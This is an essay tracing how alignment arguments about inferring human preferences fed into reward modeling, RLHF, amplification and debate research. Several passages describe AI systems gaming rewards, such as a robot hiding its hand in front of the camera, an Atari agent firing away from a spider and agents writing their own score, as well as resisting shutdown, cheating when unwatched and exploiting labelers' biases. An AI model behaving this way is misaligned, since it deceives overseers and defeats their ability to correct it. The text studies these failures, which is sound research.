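Labelers' choices determine a reward function only relative to an assumed planner, which is a model of how labelers turn preferences into choices. Suppose labelers choose clip A over clip B 88% of the time. Under the plain Bradley-Terry formula, A's reward is higher by about 2. If 10% of the answers are random, the same data put A ahead by about 2.5. If labelers tend to choose the clip they like less, reversing the plain formula puts B ahead by about 2. All three accounts fit the 88% exactly, so researchers have to choose between them based on what they believe about labelers.

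Nobody needs to take the reversed account seriously, because labelers who have agreed to pick the better clip will usually try to do so. This also makes comparisons easier to interpret than most behavior. Someone who drives badly, for example, may lack skill or may be in a hurry, and it can be hard to tell which. The danger for RLHF is a planner that is roughly right but omits a particular bias, such as the taste for smooth movement in the earlier example. The theorem explains why no number of comparisons will reveal the omission, but it doesn't show how large the resulting error will be.

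A fixed planner can also lead a system to misread preferences when it can influence the people it learns from. Armstrong and Mindermann mention software that shows people manipulative advertisements and then infers from the sales that they really like the product. Software that assumes people are always rational will count whatever they do after the manipulation as what they wanted. RLHF makes a similar assumption about its labelers, so a policy that learns to impress them affects the reward model in the same way as one that learns to do the task well.

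Later theory distinguishes harmful ambiguity from harmless ambiguity. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) characterized what demonstrations or comparisons of behavior leave undetermined about a reward function, even with infinite data. It also analyzed whether this ambiguity matters for the reward's intended use. For instance, doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, but reversing the sign of every reward does not.

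### Are ordinary assumptions about people enough?

Even if assumptions are unavoidable, one commenter on the reprint of Armstrong's post thought good ones were fairly easy to find. That morning the commenter had picked up a knife and made a sandwich, but could have used the knife for self-harm instead. According to the anti-rational account, the commenter had wanted to be stabbed, and according to the indifferent account, the commenter had no preference. That seemed to the commenter reason enough to discard both accounts. The commenter concluded that there were plenty of natural assumptions, and that needing some was not a strong argument against IRL.

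Armstrong agreed that such tests eliminate the absurd pairs in his post. He denied that they leave a safe pair, because the space of reward functions is enormous and a great many wrong reward functions would pass. He thought that adding tests until only the right one remained would amount to writing it by hand. He asked for an explicit list of constraints and predicted that it would be tricky to write.

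The commenter then proposed scoring pairs higher if they are simple, predict what people do and don't do, and give higher rewards to the things people do than to the things they avoid. Machine learning would find the pair with the best score. This would handle the knife example. But requiring rewards to match behavior assumes that people mostly do what they want, and it would count Maria's tea as evidence that she prefers tea.

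Another reply in the discussion raised a more serious case, in which people's actions make a terrible future more likely than random actions would, for reasons nobody yet understands. A system that assumes people are good at getting what they want would infer that they want that future.

The evidence favors the commenter's conclusion for a limited task, because people read each other's intentions well enough to trade, drive and cooperate. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and infer that people must share normative assumptions they did not learn from observation, since the theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines. A commenter added that people can read intentions this way mainly when they are already similar.

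In a limited task, researchers can also check the result, as they could with the backflip. One referee similarly argued that existing IRL methods do not guarantee finding the true reward but still perform close enough. Armstrong's reply matters more in the ambitious case, where a system will act on the learned reward in situations nobody has checked.

### Learning the biases from data

Shah and colleagues began their experiment on learning biases from the impossibility result, which they credited to both Armstrong and Mindermann's proof and Christiano's essay. They first assumed that a person plans in the same way on similar tasks. Under that assumption, a person who consistently minimizes −R still looks exactly like one who maximizes R, so the researchers also had to assume either that some rewards were known or that behavior was near-optimal.

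Twelve simulated people navigated grids of 14 by 14 squares, with a reward or penalty on seven squares of each grid. Six planned without noise: the short-sighted and overconfident ones, an underconfident one, an optimal one, and two that overvalued immediate rewards, one of which didn't foresee the temptation while the other planned around it. The other six were noisy versions of the same planners.

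Each method received 8,000 demonstrations. A neural network designed to imitate a standard planning algorithm represented the person's planner. In the method with known rewards, the researchers trained the network on 7,000 demonstrations to learn the planner, then used it to infer the rewards behind the other 1,000. In the method without known rewards, they first trained the network on simulated optimal behavior, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together. They then planned optimally with each inferred reward and measured how much of the maximum true reward the resulting plan collected. The group averages below come from the results for individual planners in the paper's appendix.

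| Method | Six without noise | Six with noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes optimal behavior | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
| Network that assumes noisy rationality | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| Network that learns the planner from known rewards | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| Network that learns planner and rewards together, after practice on optimal behavior | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
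| The same without the practice | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Exact planning algorithm that assumes near-optimal behavior | 95.8% | 48.1% | 71.9% |

Removing the training on optimal behavior, and with it the assumption that people are close to optimal, reduced the result to almost nothing. But when the planner was optimal, the version without this training predicted moves on new grids better than any other method, with 72% accuracy against 64% for the version with it. The exact algorithm recovered 98% of the reward in the same case but predicted only 26% of the moves. These accuracies are hard to interpret because several moves are often equally good, but they illustrate Christiano's point that predicting people well is different from knowing what they want.

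These figures support Shah and colleagues' conclusion about the harm from the network's planning errors only for demonstrators without noise. For them, the exact algorithm did better even though it ignored their biases. With noisy demonstrators, it did far worse on average than either of the successful learning methods. An exact algorithm that allowed for noise might have done better than all of them, but the appendix includes no such test. The demonstrators were all simulated, so the experiment shows that weak assumptions can be enough when they are true, but not that they are true of real people.

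### Who cited the proof and the experiment

The work on the proof and the work on the experiment were closely connected. The conference version of the proof describes an anonymous paper then under review, *Inferring reward functions from demonstrators with unknown biases*, as a promising first try. Its title and method suggest that it was an earlier version of Shah and colleagues' paper. A commenter on Armstrong's reprinted post recommended the same work. Shah and colleagues cited Steinhardt's post and the one he wrote with Evans for the claim that a wrong assumption about a person's biases can lead to arbitrarily bad performance.

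The connection with RLHF was much weaker. Armstrong and Mindermann did not cite the 2017 preference-learning paper, although they thanked three of its authors. DeepMind's November 2018 agenda cited the proof, but Ibarz and colleagues' paper from the same month did not.

Shah and colleagues' experiment was better received in research on inferring rewards. *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (2021) lists it alongside Steinhardt and Evans's post. *Human irrationality* (2021) also cites it, and gives an example of a bias that makes a person easier to understand. A rational person avoids a hole no matter which of two rewards is larger, so their behavior doesn't show which one is. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward. An observer who knows about the optimism can therefore learn more from the optimist than from the rational person, which suggests that not knowing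 people's biases is a bigger obstacle to learning what they want than the biases themselves.

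## DeepMind's 2018 reward modeling agenda

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, which Jan Leike and five co-authors posted in November 2018, cites Armstrong and Mindermann's proof, two forum posts and an essay from Christiano's blog. The 2017 preference-learning paper and the Atari paper cited none of these. Leike and his co-authors knew a good deal of the forum debate. They cite the proof as evidence of a weakness in inverse reinforcement learning, but assume that their own method can learn what users want.

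The agenda sets out a research direction and lists what could go wrong, but it contains no new experiments. According to AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike spent four years at DeepMind on this line of work before he joined OpenAI in early 2021.

### Two assumptions

The agenda's first assumption is that a machine can learn a user's intentions accurately enough. As evidence, Leike and colleagues cite the fact that most people learn what others want, even though this requires understanding many vague concepts. Neural networks have also learned vague concepts, such as the difference between pictures of cats and dogs, when they had enough labeled examples. Some intentions may have no precise definition, and a machine could learn those only from examples.

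The comparison with cats and dogs omits how much easier those labels are to get right and to check. Labelers rarely mistake a cat for a dog, and others can correct the label when one does. When a user approves a business plan, there is no known correct answer to check the approval against, and the user may make the same mistake every time. Leike and colleagues mention two problems after stating the assumption, but both are failures of the network: adversarial inputs can fool it, and it performs poorly on data unlike its training data.

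Assumption 2 is that for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing the right behavior. Leike called this the central claim of reward modeling in a Future of Life Institute interview, *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019). He said he could tell from a video whether an agent had done a backflip, though he couldn't do one himself.

Leike and colleagues acknowledge an exception for yes-or-no questions, where judging an answer requires knowing the right one. They reply that the user can also ask for an explanation, which is typically easier to check than to produce. They also cite complexity theory as support. Known algorithms can take exponential time to find a round trip that visits every point of a network exactly once, but a computer can quickly check a proposed trip.

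The analogy is only suggestive, because a valid round trip has an exact definition and can be checked without error. A person may find a research paper easy to judge and still judge it wrongly, as the evaluators did with the robot that only appeared to grasp an object. The assumption also holds better for some tasks than for others. *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, a later essay on the EA Forum, argues that some alignment research is easier to evaluate than the rest.

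The agenda proposes recursive reward modeling, which is related to Christiano's amplification scheme, for work that people cannot judge without help. To train an agent to write fantasy novels, for example, users would first train simpler agents to summarize a plot, check spelling and describe how the characters develop, and would then use these agents' output to judge the novel. The simpler agents could themselves be trained with help from still simpler ones.

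Leike and colleagues leave open whether errors accumulate from level to level. If each level kept 95% of the accuracy of the one below, five levels would keep 77%. In the 2019 interview, Leike guessed that a depth of three to five would be enough for many tasks, and said his team had done little work on how errors add up. He described human error as something that happens every once in a while, which covers the random mistakes that the 10% term allows for, but not mistakes that people make consistently.

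### A proof that the right reward exists

Agents with badly chosen goals may resist being switched off, cause damage while pursuing those goals, cheat when nobody is watching, or create other agents that don't share the user's aims. Leike and colleagues hope to solve all such problems together by giving the agent the correct reward function. They justify this hope with a short proof that such a function exists.

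Call a complete record of what an agent has observed and done a history, and let H be the set of histories in which the agent behaves as intended and causes none of these problems. Now define a reward that pays the agent every few steps if its history belongs to H, and pays nothing otherwise. An agent that stays in H collects every payment, and an agent that strays misses some. The agent that collects the most reward will therefore stay in H, provided that H isn't empty. (Strictly, the argument also needs some way of acting that keeps the agent in H whatever chance events occur.)

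The forum writers had not denied any of this. Armstrong and Mindermann had proved only that behavior does not reveal the right reward function, which can be true even if such a function exists. Writing down the reward in the agenda's proof requires knowing which histories belong to H, and the user's feedback is supposed to establish that.

If the user approves of the robot that holds its hand between the camera and the object, the feedback describes a different set of histories, one that includes this trick. The same proof shows that a reward function exists for that set too, and an agent could maximize it without grasping anything.

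Leike and colleagues add several practical conditions. The reward model must be able to represent the right function, learn it from a reasonable amount of data and generalize correctly, and the trained agent must behave closely enough to H. They do not include the user's accuracy among these conditions.

### Five challenges

The agenda then turns to what could stop reward modeling from working on harder tasks.

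| Challenge | What can go wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of feedback | Users cannot afford to give enough judgments | Annotating about 500,000 hours of existing films would cost some $50 million |
| Feedback distribution | The reward model is wrong about situations the agent has not visited | The agent stays away from a good option because the model undervalues it |
| Reward hacking | The agent exploits an error in the reward model, or interferes with the process that computes the reward | Players can run their own code from inside *Super Mario World*, so an agent could in theory write itself a higher score |
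| Unacceptable outcomes | Some mistakes are too costly to make even once | A cooking robot uses a poisonous ingredient |
| Reward-result gap | The reward is right, but the agent fails to learn the behavior it calls for | The agent explores too little to find the best policy |

Leike and colleagues discuss ten possible remedies, from giving feedback throughout training to having agents search for the reward model's weak points. They write that arguably one of the biggest open questions, and possibly the approach's greatest weakness, is whether better reward models can prevent agents from exploiting the models' errors. In the 2019 interview, Leike described an example from the Atari game Hero. The agent learned to stand close to a spider, fire, and turn so that the shot went the other way. The reward model rewarded the shot as if it would hit, so the agent kept doing it.

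In that example, a person watching can see that the spider survived. Leike and colleagues list no challenge about users who consistently misjudge what they see, though they do not claim that the list is complete. They write that a model with enough capacity and infinite data from the right distribution can learn the correct reward function, in the extreme case as a lookup table.

The lookup table in Christiano's essay on goal inference records what a person would do, including their mistakes. The table in the agenda would list the correct reward for every situation, and researchers could fill it in only if somebody gave them correct rewards. If they used a user's answers, they would get a table like Christiano's. The claim in the agenda is true if "the right distribution" includes accurate feedback, but then it assumes what Christiano disputes.

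Leike and colleagues define the reward-result gap as the difference between the reward model and the reward function that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover from the agent's policy. This definition has the same problem, because by Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem a policy alone does not determine a reward function. The definition also needs an assumption about how the agent falls short of its goal.

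### What the agenda cites

Of the about 185 entries in the reference list, two are forum posts, Arbital's *Optimization daemons* and Scott Garrabrant's *Sources of intuitions and data on AGI*, from LessWrong. Christiano's *Directions and desiderata for AI alignment* is the only essay about alignment from a researcher's own blog. Alex Irpan's essay is also from his own site, but it is about why deep reinforcement learning often fails. The list also includes safety posts from company blogs, DeepMind's *Building safe artificial intelligence* and OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild*, which fall outside the four classes.

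Five entries come from alignment organizations. Three are technical reports from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) or its predecessor, including Soares's *The value learning problem* and Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent extrapolated volition*. The fourth is *Embedded agency*, a series by Abram Demski and Garrabrant on MIRI's website, and the fifth is a web page by the research nonprofit Ought. Papers that present forum arguments are harder to count because it is often unclear where an argument began. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof is certainly one.

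These totals depend on which copy of a work a paper cites. The Alignment Forum was also publishing *Embedded agency* that autumn, as one of its three launch series. If Leike and colleagues had linked to that copy, they would have cited three works from the forums instead of two.

| Work | Class | Point that the agenda cites it for |
|---|---|---|
| *Optimization daemons* (2016) | Forum post | An agent may have an incentive to create other, unaligned agents |
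| *Sources of intuitions and data on AGI* (2018) | Forum post | Theoretical answers about agents are mainly a source of intuition |
| *Directions and desiderata* (2017) | Blog essay | Earlier work on defining and classifying the problems |
| *The value learning problem* (2015) | Alignment organization | Earlier work on defining and classifying the problems |
| *Embedded agency* (2018) | Alignment organization | An agent that is part of its environment may have no clean boundary with it |
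| *Coherent extrapolated volition* (2004) | Alignment organization | Philosophers have discussed the alignment problem since Asimov's stories |

Some of these works are more relevant to the agenda than the citations suggest. Arbital's page is mainly about what happens when a powerful search process produces something that pursues its own goals. Natural selection did this when it produced humans, whose goals no longer reliably track reproduction. The page lists four ways to stay safe, and only the last concerns agents that an AI creates. Mesa-optimization was previously called "optimization daemons", according to Alignment Forum's *mesa optimization*.

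If training produced an agent of this kind, it might ignore even a perfect reward. The closest problem in the agenda is the reward-result gap, but the causes it lists are more ordinary, such as sparse rewards and stalled training. Under this report's grading, the agenda cites the page but omits its main argument. In 2019 Leike called mesa-optimizers an open question and said he would like to see a demonstration of one arising unexpectedly in training.

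The agenda shows more influence from Christiano's essay, or at least a strong resemblance to it. Christiano wanted alignment methods to be secure, competitive and scalable, while Leike and colleagues want theirs to be scalable, economical and pragmatic. The two lists mean much the same by "scalable", and "economical", like "competitive", means that aligned systems should not cost more or perform worse than others. The lists differ on "secure" and "pragmatic". Christiano asked for methods that would work even if nature behaved like an adversary, while Leike and colleagues aim for a minimal viable product and for systems that are more aligned than current ones.

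Leike and colleagues cited Christiano's essay, which also links to his earlier one on goal inference, where he made the argument about human mistakes. They did not cite the earlier essay, Steinhardt's posts on wrong models, or anything from the 2018 essay series.

### Where the hard arguments went

In their section on alternatives to reward modeling, Leike and colleagues list two shortcomings of inverse reinforcement learning. The first is that behavior does not determine the reward function. An agent can identify the reward if people are fully rational and it can choose which tasks to give them, and researchers can relax some of the assumptions about rationality. But Leike and colleagues concede, citing Armstrong and Mindermann's proof, that the problem is impossible to solve in full generality. The second shortcoming is that acting is an inefficient way to communicate. Asking for coffee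 at eight every morning is much easier than making it oneself for several days while a machine watches.

Just before this, Leike and colleagues describe inverse reinforcement learning as a form of reward modeling in which the feedback is behavior. But giving a judgment is also behavior, so the first shortcoming applies to comparisons too.

Leike and colleagues come close to acknowledging this in an earlier passage on user feedback. They write that people generally do poorly at giving rewards directly, and that in the longer term algorithms should adapt to the way people give feedback. They then ask how an algorithm could learn to interpret feedback without already knowing how. This is essentially Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, but Leike and colleagues cite no one here. They suggest starting with well-established kinds of feedback, such as comparisons and demonstrations, and using these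 to learn to interpret others. Interpreting those first kinds would still require a model of human error.

They probably knew the arguments, even though they overlooked the connection. Tom Everitt and Shane Legg, two of the six authors, had helped prove the closely related theorem of May 2017. The agenda also cites the 2017 paper, but for reward hacking and the need to judge situations the agent has never visited, and it doesn't mention the impossibility result. The acknowledgments thank Christiano and Owain Evans, among others, for detailed feedback. Christiano had written one of the pieces that Shah had just reprinted, and Evans had written another with Steinhardt.

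Leike and colleagues set aside what they call the "preference payload", which covers whose preferences an agent should follow, how to weigh different users against one another, and when an agent should disobey. They write that these questions are obviously important but outside the paper's scope, and that their method should work with any ethical view if users can supply enough feedback. Yudkowsky's *Coherent extrapolated volition* addresses these questions by proposing that a powerful AI do what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly, but Leike and colleagues cite it only in their short history of the alignment problem.

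Leike and colleagues reply more fully to agent foundations, MIRI's theoretical research on idealized agents. They say that some of its questions have turned out to be quite difficult, and that even formal solutions would leave a gap between theory and the alignment of real agents. They conclude that, for now, the answers from this research are better understood as "intuition pumps" than as direct solutions. Leike had worked on such questions himself and written a paper with MIRI researchers. He told the Future of Life Institute that he moved to experiments because deep reinforcement learning was making progress and had very little theory behind it.

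### A narrower goal or an assumed answer?

There is a good case that the agenda answers the forum arguments by attempting less than ambitious value learning. Leike and colleagues want an agent to carry out one user's intentions for the task at hand, and they say explicitly that they are not trying to learn the entire preference payload. Their users are also trying to make themselves understood, while the people in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem merely act. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people read each other's intentions fairly well, and Assumption 1 starts from the same observation.

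It is also reasonable for a research agenda to make assumptions. "Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" includes a disclaimer that success is not guaranteed, and it proposes experiments to test whether the approach could scale. By December 2019, Leike said, reward modeling had worked on every problem his team had tried, including training agents to follow written instructions in simulated 3D environments.

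Leike also accepted that the method had limits. For example, he did not think it was well suited to moral philosophy. He could judge whether an agent's book on the subject was novel or interesting, but real progress would mean changing his own values in the right direction, and he didn't know how to evaluate that.

The case against the agenda begins with its ambition. Its introduction mentions tasks as complex as running a business, and Christiano had used running a company as an example of a task for which simple models of human error would not be enough. Leike and colleagues also want the method to work for agents with superhuman performance in many domains, and the learned reward to remove a whole class of safety problems.

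What a person intends by a single request then has to include a great deal. Someone who asks a robot for coffee also wants it to leave the vase standing, let people switch it off, and not build other robots that ignore their wishes. Few people would think to mention these things, so the reward model must learn them some other way. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, people can fill in such gaps because they share normative assumptions, which a neural network may lack. Leike and colleagues partly concede the point when they write that an agent may need the right inductive bias (a built-in tendency to generalize in one way rather than another) as well as plenty of labeled data.

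Both cases are right, but about different objections. Narrowing the goal is a fair answer to the demand for a complete theory of values, and with only one user there is no need to weigh people's preferences against each other. But this does not answer Christiano's argument about mistakes, because one user can consistently misjudge the results of one task, and the agenda's only response to that problem is Assumption 1.

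### How forum readers received it

*New safety research agenda* (Vika, 2018) announced the paper on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum on 20 November. Wei Dai, a long-time forum writer, asked whether it was just part of Christiano's agenda. Christiano replied that recursive reward modeling fitted his framework but that, as far as he knew, DeepMind had arrived at it mostly independently.

Dai also argued that users are known to be safe only in a narrow range of situations, and that a very intelligent AI might change a user's environment until it was far outside that range. Dai could not find this problem anywhere in the paper. Leike called it obviously important and said DeepMind was thinking about it, but that it was out of scope. He considered aligning a single agent with a single user the hardest technical part of the alignment problem.

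Dai did not think the two problems could be separated so easily. In Dai's example, the user is an AI with a partial utility function, which gives reasonable values in familiar situations and a mixture of "I don't know" and random extrapolation everywhere else. Another agent tries to help by maximizing that function and ends up in situations where the values make no sense. The second agent is aligned with its user by a naive definition, but Dai expected many people to find that unacceptable. Dai would have accepted the more modest claim that nobody yet knew how to align an agent even with a safe user, and that this easier problem would be good practice. But Dai thought researchers who made that claim should say clearly which problems would remain, so that alignment would not look easier than it is.

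This objection still applies if the goal is narrowed, because it already concerns a single user. It also resembles Christiano's argument, since both are about people whose judgments are unreliable. Nobody in the thread mentioned Christiano's goal inference essay or the impossibility proof, although Christiano took part and Shah had reprinted his essay and Armstrong's post that same month.

Shah reviewed the agenda in *Alignment Newsletter #34* and called it a specific kind of narrow value learning, because it would learn rewards for particular tasks instead of a "true human utility function". His practical concern was that users would need to see results quickly, but an agent that teaches math to children might take months to produce any. He also disliked reward functions because people find them unintuitive to work with. He did not fault the agenda for leaving out the arguments of the series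 he was editing.

By January 2020 Shah had become more optimistic about recursive reward modeling, mainly, he thought, because he now saw more value in methods for performing specific tasks, relative to methods for inferring human values. He was responding to an interview with the Future of Life Institute in which Leike also said that the safety community published too many vague blog posts, which were hard to criticize or build on. Leike liked blog posts for getting ideas across, but advised anyone who wanted machine learning researchers to engage with the details to write a technical paper in those researchers' terms. Shah agreed with much of this, though he saw more value than Leike did in conceptual work based on fuzzy intuitions, and wanted people to put more effort into explaining it.

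## Amplification and debate, from blog posts to papers

Christiano had already done what Leike recommended. Between 2014 and 2017, he worked out on his blog how a person might supervise a machine that outperforms them at a task. In 2018 he and colleagues at OpenAI turned this work into two technical papers, one on amplification and one on debate, and later RLHF experiments built on them. These ideas reached the RLHF papers more completely than any others from the forums. Yet neither paper cites the blog posts, and both drop one of the posts' main purposes, defining what a person would want after long reflection.

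### The essays, 2014 to 2017

The first essay, from 1 December 2014, proposed approval-directed agents. Such an agent estimates how highly its human overseer would rate each available action after considering it at length, and takes the action with the highest estimate rather than pursuing a goal. Christiano expected its mistakes to be mild, because an agent with a badly specified goal has a reason to hide the problem from its owner, whereas an approval-directed agent with a careless overseer will probably just perform poorly.

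The drawback is that Arthur takes an action only if it would look good to Hugh. In chess, Arthur would choose the moves that Hugh thinks are strong, which may not be the strongest. In a later essay, *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano describes the agent as choosing whatever its operator would consider good "upon reflection", and notes that this phrase needs a formal definition.

On 29 January 2016, Christiano proposed a way to specify "a human's enlightened judgment" precisely. He imagined that a person named Hugh has a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had it. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, and so on without end. Christiano called this process HCH, for "humans consulting HCH". He thought it was the best specification so far, though he granted that it had plenty of problems. Nobody can build HCH itself, but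 researchers could train a model to predict what Hugh would say after consulting that same model.

An essay of 2 October 2016 described a repeatable step that Christiano called capability amplification. Suppose a weak question-answering system can't determine whether table salt or sugar dissolves better in water. A person can ask it how to measure solubility, then how much salt dissolves in a liter (360 grams) and how much sugar (2 kilograms), and conclude that sugar is nearly six times as soluble. If a new system learns to give directly the answers that the person and the weak system reach together, the person can use it to tackle harder questions.

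Christiano called amplification the most plausible route to defining the goals of powerful AI systems. He thought the main alternative was inverse reinforcement learning, which still faced hard philosophical problems. One problem, which he had described in his essay on goal inference, is that nobody has an adequate model of human mistakes. Amplification tries to avoid this problem by making the person a better judge instead of working out which of their choices were wrong.

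At that point Christiano thought the topic would suit philosophers better than machine learning researchers, but a year later it looked more practical. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero had learned to play Go by using search to improve on its network's moves, then training the network to imitate the improved moves. In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017), he pointed out that researchers could put a candidate amplification scheme into the same architecture and find out by experiment what worked.

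### Amplification as a training method

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, presented amplification as a way to train a model on tasks that are too complicated for a person to perform or judge. A person, H, works with several copies of the model, X, and X learns to match what they achieve together. Four processes run at the same time:

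1. H takes a question, splits it into subquestions, gets answers to them from X, and combines these into an overall answer.
2. A second model learns to imitate H's choices, which reduces the work H has to do.
3. The imitator takes H's place and works with X to answer many more questions.
4. X learns to give those answers directly, without the subquestions.

One of the paper's five test tasks gives X a rule for shuffling 64 items and asks where an item will be after up to 63 shuffles. To find an item's position after 20 shuffles, H asks where it will be after 10, then where an item starting there will be after 10 more. X's answers are random at first, but H can work out the result of two or three shuffles without X's help. Once X has learned those, H can use X's answers to work out four to seven shuffles, then eight to fifteen, and so on.

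A hard-coded program played H in all five tasks. X learned them almost as quickly as a network that trained on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the program, while the other network needed tens of millions of correct answers. The experiment showed that the loop can work without an external measure of success. As Christiano and colleagues acknowledge, it did not show whether people can break real problems into pieces. OpenAI described the idea as being in its very early stages in its announcement, *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018).

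The paper devotes one sentence to the argument of Christiano's goal inference essay, which the 2017 preference-learning paper had left out. Learning from human behavior how to do tasks beyond human ability would require a model that predicts what people would prefer if they had no cognitive limitations. According to the paper, no data can show which such model is correct, because researchers never observe people's true preferences. Christiano and his co-authors cite two papers to describe inverse reinforcement learning but name no source for the objection, so the sentence counts as restatement.

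Amplification is presented as a strategy that does not require a model of human error. It relies instead on the assumption that people make fewer mistakes when they have more help, but help corrects only some mistakes. Suppose labelers overrate a robot's smooth movement. If they do so because they have not noticed that the robot dropped the cup, a subquestion about the cup will correct them. If they would overrate smoothness even with every relevant fact in front of them, the error will affect how they combine the answers to subquestions, and the model being trained will learn it.

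### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei first described debate in *AI safety via debate* in May 2018, five months before the amplification paper, although they had found the method while trying to understand amplification better. Two copies of a model each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A person decides which copy gave the most true and useful information, and both copies are trained to win.

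Suppose a person asks two debaters, Alice and Bob, where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side can say nothing more that would change the person's mind. The person never sees a full list of arguments about Alaska and Bali, only the line of argument that two strong opponents thought most important. If Alice gives up on Alaska halfway through and proposes Hawaii, she loses, because Bob has already refuted her answer.

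Debate depends on it being harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues support this with an analogy from complexity theory. A judge who can only check proposed answers quickly can settle problems in the class NP. With perfect debaters, the same judge can settle problems in PSPACE, which researchers believe is much larger. For example, one debater, Alice, might claim to know how many primes there are below a million. She states the total for each half of the range, her opponent Bob says which half she has wrong, and she divides that half again. After about 20 rounds, the judge only has to check whether one number is prime.

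The experiment used pictures of handwritten digits, with a neural network as the judge. When the judge saw six pixels chosen at random, it identified 59.4% of the digits correctly. Two debaters who could see the whole picture then took turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. The honest debater won 88.9% of the time. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. The comparison is not exact. In a debate the judge chose between two digits instead of ten, which made its task easier, but the liar could try all nine wrong digits and needed only one to succeed.

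### Human error as something to measure

The PSPACE result assumes that the judge has limited abilities but never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues also consider human judges, and they take human error more seriously than the 2017 paper did. They cite psychological research on belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion fits what one already believes. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, Bob may be unable to change the judge's mind. They also worry about arguments that rely on concepts the judge cannot understand. They conclude that whether people judge well enough is an empirical question, and that successful lies could be disastrous.

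The remedies they suggest include choosing better judges, training them, and taking a majority vote. Voting helps when judges make independent mistakes but makes errors more likely when they share a bias. In the earlier example, labelers who overrated smoothness chose the worse clip 62% of the time, and a majority of 101 such labelers would choose it about 99% of the time.

In *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019), published in the online journal *Distill*, Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell argued that machine learning researchers could not settle questions about human reasoning and bias by themselves. They proposed experiments in which people play the debaters as well as the judge, so that research could begin before AI systems could debate in ordinary language.

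In their paper, Irving and Askell tried to deal with human error without first having a theory of it. They wanted to find out which mistakes survive a debate, whereas Christiano had asked in his essay for a model of people's mistakes. But researchers can score a debate only if they already know the right answer. They may not know it for moral questions, so Irving and colleagues had suggested measuring how longer debates change a known bias. Such a test could show that debate reduces that bias, but it could not reveal a bias that the researchers share with the judges.

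### Summarizing books and criticizing summaries

In recursive reward modeling, proposed in DeepMind's 2018 agenda, each round is ordinary RLHF except that trained assistants help the labelers judge the model's behavior. In the amplification paper, the copies of X instead help H produce answers for X to imitate.

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI tried a version of this on whole novels. Christiano and Leike managed the team. A fixed program cut each book into about 200 passages. A version of GPT-3 summarized the passages, then summarized groups of those summaries, and continued until it had one summary of the book. Labelers wrote example summaries and compared pairs of the model's attempts, and the researchers trained the model on both. When labelers judged a higher-level summary, they read only the summaries below it. Having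 them read whole books would have cost more than 50 times as much per judgment.

The researchers tested the system on 40 popular books from 2020. Two labelers read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the other summaries on a scale from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and more than 15% scored 5, but on average they were much worse than the human ones, and many read like lists of events.

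DeepMind's agenda had left open whether errors would build up from level to level, and in book summarization they did. Summaries of whole books scored lower than the summaries at any single step. In a passage from *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand for a dance, and the model, which saw only that passage, wrote that he asked for her hand in marriage. Dividing up a task makes each judgment easier, but it can also hide mistakes like this one. Labelers at the next level could not have caught it from the summary alone, because they were judging against the model's text instead of Austen's.

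Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, tested a simpler kind of help that resembles one move in a debate. They trained language models to point out flaws in short summaries, then asked labelers to find as many flaws as they could, either alone or with eight critiques from the best model. Labelers criticized 54% of the model's own summaries when working alone and 78% with help. Other summaries contained a flaw that their writers had deliberately made hard to detect. Labelers found it 27% of the time alone and 45% with help.

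These figures suggest that assistance can correct oversights, at least on a task that people already do fairly well. Saunders and colleagues did not train a model by reinforcement learning on the assisted judgments. They also found that models could sometimes recognize a bad summary without being able to write a critique explaining the problem, and for summaries this gap did not shrink in larger models.

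They restate part of the argument about human mistakes, writing that if labelers don't check carefully, a model may learn to produce answers that look good but exploit human biases. They add that their measurements would be especially unreliable if labelers missed flaws systematically rather than independently. The 10% error term in the 2017 paper did not distinguish between these cases.

### What the papers cited

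The table leaves out posts on company blogs, such as OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild*, which the first three papers cite.

| Paper | Christiano's original essays | Other forum posts, or alignment writing on personal websites |
|---|---|---|
| Irving and colleagues, 2018 | None | A page on Eliezer Yudkowsky's website about whether an AI could talk a person into releasing it |
| Christiano and colleagues, 2018 | None | None |
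| Wu and colleagues, 2021 | None | None, though they cite a report by the nonprofit Ought |
| Saunders and colleagues, 2022 | None | At least four Alignment Forum posts from 2020 and 2021 |

The two later papers credit the ideas to the 2018 papers, including DeepMind's agenda. Citing the papers is normal once an idea has appeared in one, but this does not explain why the 2018 papers left out the essays. The amplification paper presents amplification as a new method, although Christiano had been writing about it for two years.

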